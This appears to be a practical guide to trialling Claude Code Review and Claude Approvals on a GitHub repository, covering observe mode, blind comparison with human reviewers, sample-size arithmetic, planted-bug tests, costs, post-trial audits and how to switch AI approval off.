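| Step | What to look at first |
|---|---|
| Code Review on one repository, with a monthly spending limit | How long pull requests wait for a person, how many need a revert or a correction later, and what GitHub requires before a merge |
| PR Steward in Manual mode | The average cost of a review, the findings developers rejected, and the bugs colleagues found that Code Review didn't |
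| The approval policy in observe mode | How often developers undid PR Steward's pushes, and whether any push weakened a test |
| Enforcement, with Claude Approvals as a required check | The results of the trial, and who can bypass GitHub's rules |

The figures in the first row are the easiest to neglect and the hardest to reconstruct later. Wang reports that the Claude Code team tracks the median and the 95th percentile of human approvals per pull request. The shop could track the same two measures for waiting times, since a few changes can wait a week even when the typical wait is an hour.

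Before the first step, somebody responsible for security should also look at the GitHub app's permissions. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, the app asks for read and write access to the code, issues and pull requests of the repositories it covers. The team can open a test pull request to confirm that the setup works. If reviews are set to start automatically, a check named "Claude Code Review" should appear within a few minutes.

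A team that only wants approvals could skip PR Steward. But if the team adds it after the trial, Claude will be approving code that an agent has repaired, which the trial didn't cover.

### What observe mode changes

Claude doesn't approve anything in observe mode, but merging the policy file can still affect the team's reviews, checks and bill. ryanvale describes all three effects, and Anthropic's documentation supports them, at least in general terms.

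**Automatic reviews can stop.** Anthropic's first example policy includes the line that keeps them running, `advisory: [claude/code_review]`. A shop's policy may contain that line in a rule that doesn't match the files being changed, so searching for it isn't enough. The shop should open one pull request in each folder, and one that spans two folders, and check whether each starts a review.

**The check usually passes.** Its neutral result counts as a pass on GitHub, but ryanvale lists some exceptions:

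- A pull request that edits the policy or a classifier may have to wait for a person, who can be the author. If the edit breaks the file, the check fails.
- If the policy on the default branch is unusable, the check fails until somebody repairs it.
- A check titled "Withheld" doesn't pass, and its summary gives the reason.
- A pull request that targets any other branch usually gets no check.

**The team may have to pay even in observe mode.** Anthropic's documentation lists billing among the things Claude Approvals changes, and KBY Technologies cites a report in The Register that classifiers and reviews can cost money in this mode.

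The policy also has to include the line `mode: observe`. Without it, the policy starts in `enforce` mode, and Claude can begin approving changes as soon as the file merges.

### Comparing Claude with independent reviewers

The shop should first define a bad approval, because people tend to excuse mistakes once they have seen them. It could count any change that Claude would have approved but that needed a correction before it merged. It might decide to count a wrong refund period but not a misspelt word in the documentation.

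During the trial, the existing tests and human approvals stay in place. For each change that Claude would approve:

1. A colleague who didn't write the change reads the request and the changed lines, then writes down whether it should merge.
2. Only then does the colleague open the pull request page, where Claude's comments are.
3. Someone records Claude's decision, the version of the policy and the exact commit.
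4. If the two verdicts differ, a third person decides who was right without knowing which verdict was Claude's.

People tend to follow an agent's view, as the specialists in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment did, so the colleague can read the change in a code editor to avoid seeing Claude's comments. If the author pushes new commits, both verdicts have to be about the new version.

A script can collect part of the record. In the version of Code Review that Anthropic documented in June, each check's details end with a count of findings, such as `{"normal": 2, "nit": 1, "pre_existing": 0}`, where `normal` means Important.

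The shop should keep separate results for each rule, because a bad approval points to different failures under each. The documentation rule lets Claude approve a change regardless of what the review finds, so a bad approval mainly shows that an author made a mistake. The test-data rule requires the change to pass review first, so a bad approval also means that Code Review missed something.

### Why agreement with hurried reviewers proves little

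Anthropic advises teams to enforce the policy when it "matches your reviewers". That is a good standard only if the reviewers are careful. Suppose 15 of 300 changes are faulty, and hurried colleagues stop three of them and approve everything else. Two imaginary agents would compare with them as follows:

| Agent | Faulty changes approved | Agreement with the colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 15 | 297 of 300 (99%) |
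| Stops exactly the 15 faulty changes | 0 | 288 of 300 (96%) |

The useless agent matches the colleagues' decisions better than the perfect agent does. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece by the software vendor Unless, describes a permission prompt as "a queue people learn to clear". Pull requests can become such a queue too, so colleagues' approvals from before the trial are poor evidence for judging Claude.

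Reading 300 changes carefully, at 15 minutes each, would take 75 hours, or five hours a week for 15 weeks. A team that can't spare the time should run a smaller trial and accept a weaker result rather than count approvals given without careful reading.

### How many cases the trial needs

If a share *p* of Claude's approvals are bad, the chance of seeing no bad ones in *n* independent approvals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So a team that sees no bad approvals in a sample of *n* can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

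| Highest rate the team will accept | Cases needed with no bad approval | Time at 20 eligible changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 1.5 weeks |
| 5% | 60 | 3 weeks |
| 2% | 150 | 7.5 weeks |
| 1% | 300 | 15 weeks |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | Almost 3 years |

KBY Technologies suggests comparing decisions for "a few weeks". Three weeks would be enough for the shop's help pages if the shop can tolerate a mistake in one page out of 20. At this pace, no trial of practical length could justify a limit of one in 1,000, which is another reason for people to keep approving login and billing changes. Only changes that Claude would approve count towards the total, so a team with five such changes a week would need more than a year to reach 300.

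One bad approval doesn't have to end the trial, but it raises the number of cases needed for a 1% limit from 300 to about 475. The team should choose the number in advance. If the true rate of bad approvals is exactly 1%, a team that accepts 300 cases with no bad approvals, but continues to 475 if it sees one, has about a 7.5% chance of a passing trial instead of 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the colleagues recognise every bad approval. If they notice only half, 300 cases with none reported support a limit of 2%, not 1%. If they noticed only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers blocked in Anthropic's experiment, the limit would be above 7%. Code reviewers may well do better, and the shop can measure its own reviewers by giving them some changes with known bugs.

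The test cases need to resemble the changes Claude will later approve. Testing Claude on 300 spelling corrections doesn't measure how well it reviews a rewritten help page on refunds, and 40 pull requests generated by the same script are closer to one case than to 40.

### Planting known bugs

Ordinary changes contain few serious bugs, so even a long trial may reveal little about how often Code Review misses them. A team can measure this in days by planting bugs. This test is useful only for rules that require a passed review, since Claude would approve a change under the documentation rule whether or not Code Review caught the bug.

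The shop should plant bugs in a private copy of its repository rather than the real one, where a bug could merge by accident. The copy should deploy nothing and have the same policy, `REVIEW.md` and `CLAUDE.md`. The test pull requests must target the copy's default branch, because otherwise the Claude Approvals check usually won't appear.

The best test bugs are ones the team has already had in its own code. The team can restore the code to the day before a faulty change, resubmit that change with its original description, and remove the later history so that Claude can't find the fix. Bugs that Claude invents may be too easy for it to find. Bugs that escaped human reviewers may be harder than average, so the test set should also include some that reviewers caught.

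Thirty faulty changes and 30 sound ones would make a reasonable first set. Without the sound ones, a reviewer that objected to everything would get a perfect score. A planted bug counts as caught only if Code Review describes that bug and doesn't pass the change. An objection to something else doesn't count, because Code Review still missed the bug.

Thirty bugs give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If Code Review catches 24, the observed miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 39%. Even so, the estimate helps predict the rate of bad approvals. If 5% of eligible changes contain a serious bug and Code Review misses the bug in 20% of them, about 1% of eligible changes would be approved with a serious bug.

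Reviews of the same change can also differ, as Claude's did in Song's experiment. The shop should therefore have Claude review each planted change three times, each time in a fresh copy of the pull request so that it can't read its earlier findings.

### What the trial costs

Anthropic bills Code Review by the tokens it uses (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and said in March that a review generally averaged $15 to $25. That figure comes from the research preview, and teams can now choose a Quick review, which should cost less. A better estimate comes from running Code Review on the chosen repository for two weeks and using the average cost that Anthropic shows administrators. Until then, the March figure gives a rough budget:

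| What the shop runs | Reviews | Cost at $15 to $25 each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 eligible changes, reviewed once | 300 | $4,500 to $7,500 |
| 300 eligible changes, reviewed on opening and after two pushes | 900 | $13,500 to $22,500 |
| 60 test changes, reviewed three times | 180 | $2,700 to $4,500 |

The colleagues' 75 hours would add $4,500 at a dollar a minute. Reviews of pull requests that Claude wouldn't approve would cost extra, as would any classifiers.

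The wording of a rule can move the shop from the first row to the second. According to ryanvale, a review listed only under `advisory`, with no level, follows the repository's trigger setting. A review named in an `if` condition may instead run when the pull request opens and again after every push. The shop's test-data rule could therefore cost several times as much per change as its documentation rule.

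These prices also weaken the case for some approvals. If a colleague needs five minutes to check a help page, the check costs $5. Paying $15 for Claude to review the page first then loses money unless the shorter wait is worth the difference. A Quick review may change that.

Claude Code sessions also cost extra. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gives an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month across enterprise deployments, or $750 to $1,250 a month for five developers. Reviewing 20 changes a week once each would cost about $1,300 to $2,200 a month at the March prices, so reviewing the code could cost more than writing it. *Manage costs effectively* recommends using a small pilot group to establish a baseline.

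The credits for Enterprise customers expire too soon for a 15-week trial, but a team could spend them on testing with the planted bugs, which doesn't depend on how quickly developers open pull requests.

The shop should have an administrator set a monthly cap on Code Review before the first review. Code Review stops at the cap, but a rule that lets Claude approve without a passed review may continue to apply, so Claude could approve documentation that no agent has read. ryanvale warns that PR Steward's spending limit doesn't guarantee a budget for Claude Approvals. Somebody should check each agent's bill weekly during the trial and record any unknown cost as unknown, not as zero.

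### Moving from observation to enforcement

The shop can test enforcement by making the Claude Approvals check required while the policy is still in observe mode. Most pull requests will pass, but a broken policy file will block merges, so the shop can find the problem before anyone depends on Claude's approvals. If the shop switches to `enforce` first, Claude's approvals will start to count before the check can block merges.

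The `mode` line applies to the whole policy. If the documentation trial finishes before the test-data trial, the shop can set the test-data rule to `claude: comments` before it enforces the policy. It will then stop learning what Claude would have approved under that rule, so it may be simpler to wait for both trials to finish.

### Checking approvals after the trial

Once Claude's approvals count, a colleague should read a random sample of the changes Claude approved, again before looking at its comments. Reading five of the 20 merged each week gives 65 cases a quarter. If none is faulty, the shop can conclude that the rate of faulty approvals that quarter was below about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 60 weeks without a faulty case, so the audit is better at detecting a large decline than at proving that Claude's approvals are still as good as they were in the trial.

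The shop should also track reverts, follow-up fixes and incidents, since reverts alone miss many repairs. It needs to decide in advance how many are too many, because small numbers vary by chance. If 3% of Claude-approved changes normally need a revert, a shop with 20 such changes a week will average between two and three reverts a month. Six or more would happen by chance in only about one month in 20, so six is a reasonable alarm threshold.

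The shop should repeat the trial when the model changes, even if Anthropic's tests show the new model is better on average, because it may miss bugs that the old one caught. The shop can run the planted bugs again within days, compare the results bug by bug, and return to observe mode for 60 ordinary cases. It should do the same after changing the review level, a classifier or the instructions in `REVIEW.md`, or after widening a rule. If nobody can tell when the model behind the reviews changes, running the planted bugs every quarter should reveal a large difference.

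The planted bugs are no longer a useful test if the team adds an instruction to `REVIEW.md` for each one Claude missed. The team should reserve half of the bugs for testing and not use them to improve the instructions.

### When to switch approval off, and who can do it

The shop should agree on its conditions before enforcement, when nobody has an approval to defend. For example:

| What happens | What the shop does | Who acts |
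|---|---|---|
| Claude approves a change that exposes data or charges customers wrongly | Turns off Claude Approvals for the organisation | An Owner of the Claude account |
| Claude-approved changes need six or more reverts in a month | Returns the policy to observe mode | The person responsible for the policy |
| Three of the last 20 audited changes are faulty | Sets the rule to `claude: comments` | The person responsible for the policy |
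| Expected reviews don't appear | Returns the policy to observe mode until they do | The person responsible for the policy |
| Spending reaches half the monthly budget in the first week | Lowers the review level or reviews less often | An Owner |

To return to observe mode, someone must change the policy file, and the change takes effect only after a person approves it and somebody merges it. Until then, Claude can keep approving changes. An Owner can turn the agent off without a pull request, so the shop needs a second Owner for when the first is on holiday. A GitHub administrator can also act at once by requiring approval from code owners.

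After the agent is switched off, somebody should dismiss Claude's existing approvals on every open pull request, because they may still count. If the check is still required, GitHub may wait for a result that never arrives and block every merge. Returning to observe mode may not stop the charges, because classifiers can keep running. ryanvale advises following Anthropic's official procedure instead of deleting the policy file, then checking the Code Review settings and GitHub's merge rules.

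The shop should practise this once before enforcement. An Owner turns the agent off, a developer opens a harmless pull request, and the team confirms that it can still merge with a colleague's approval and can't merge without one.
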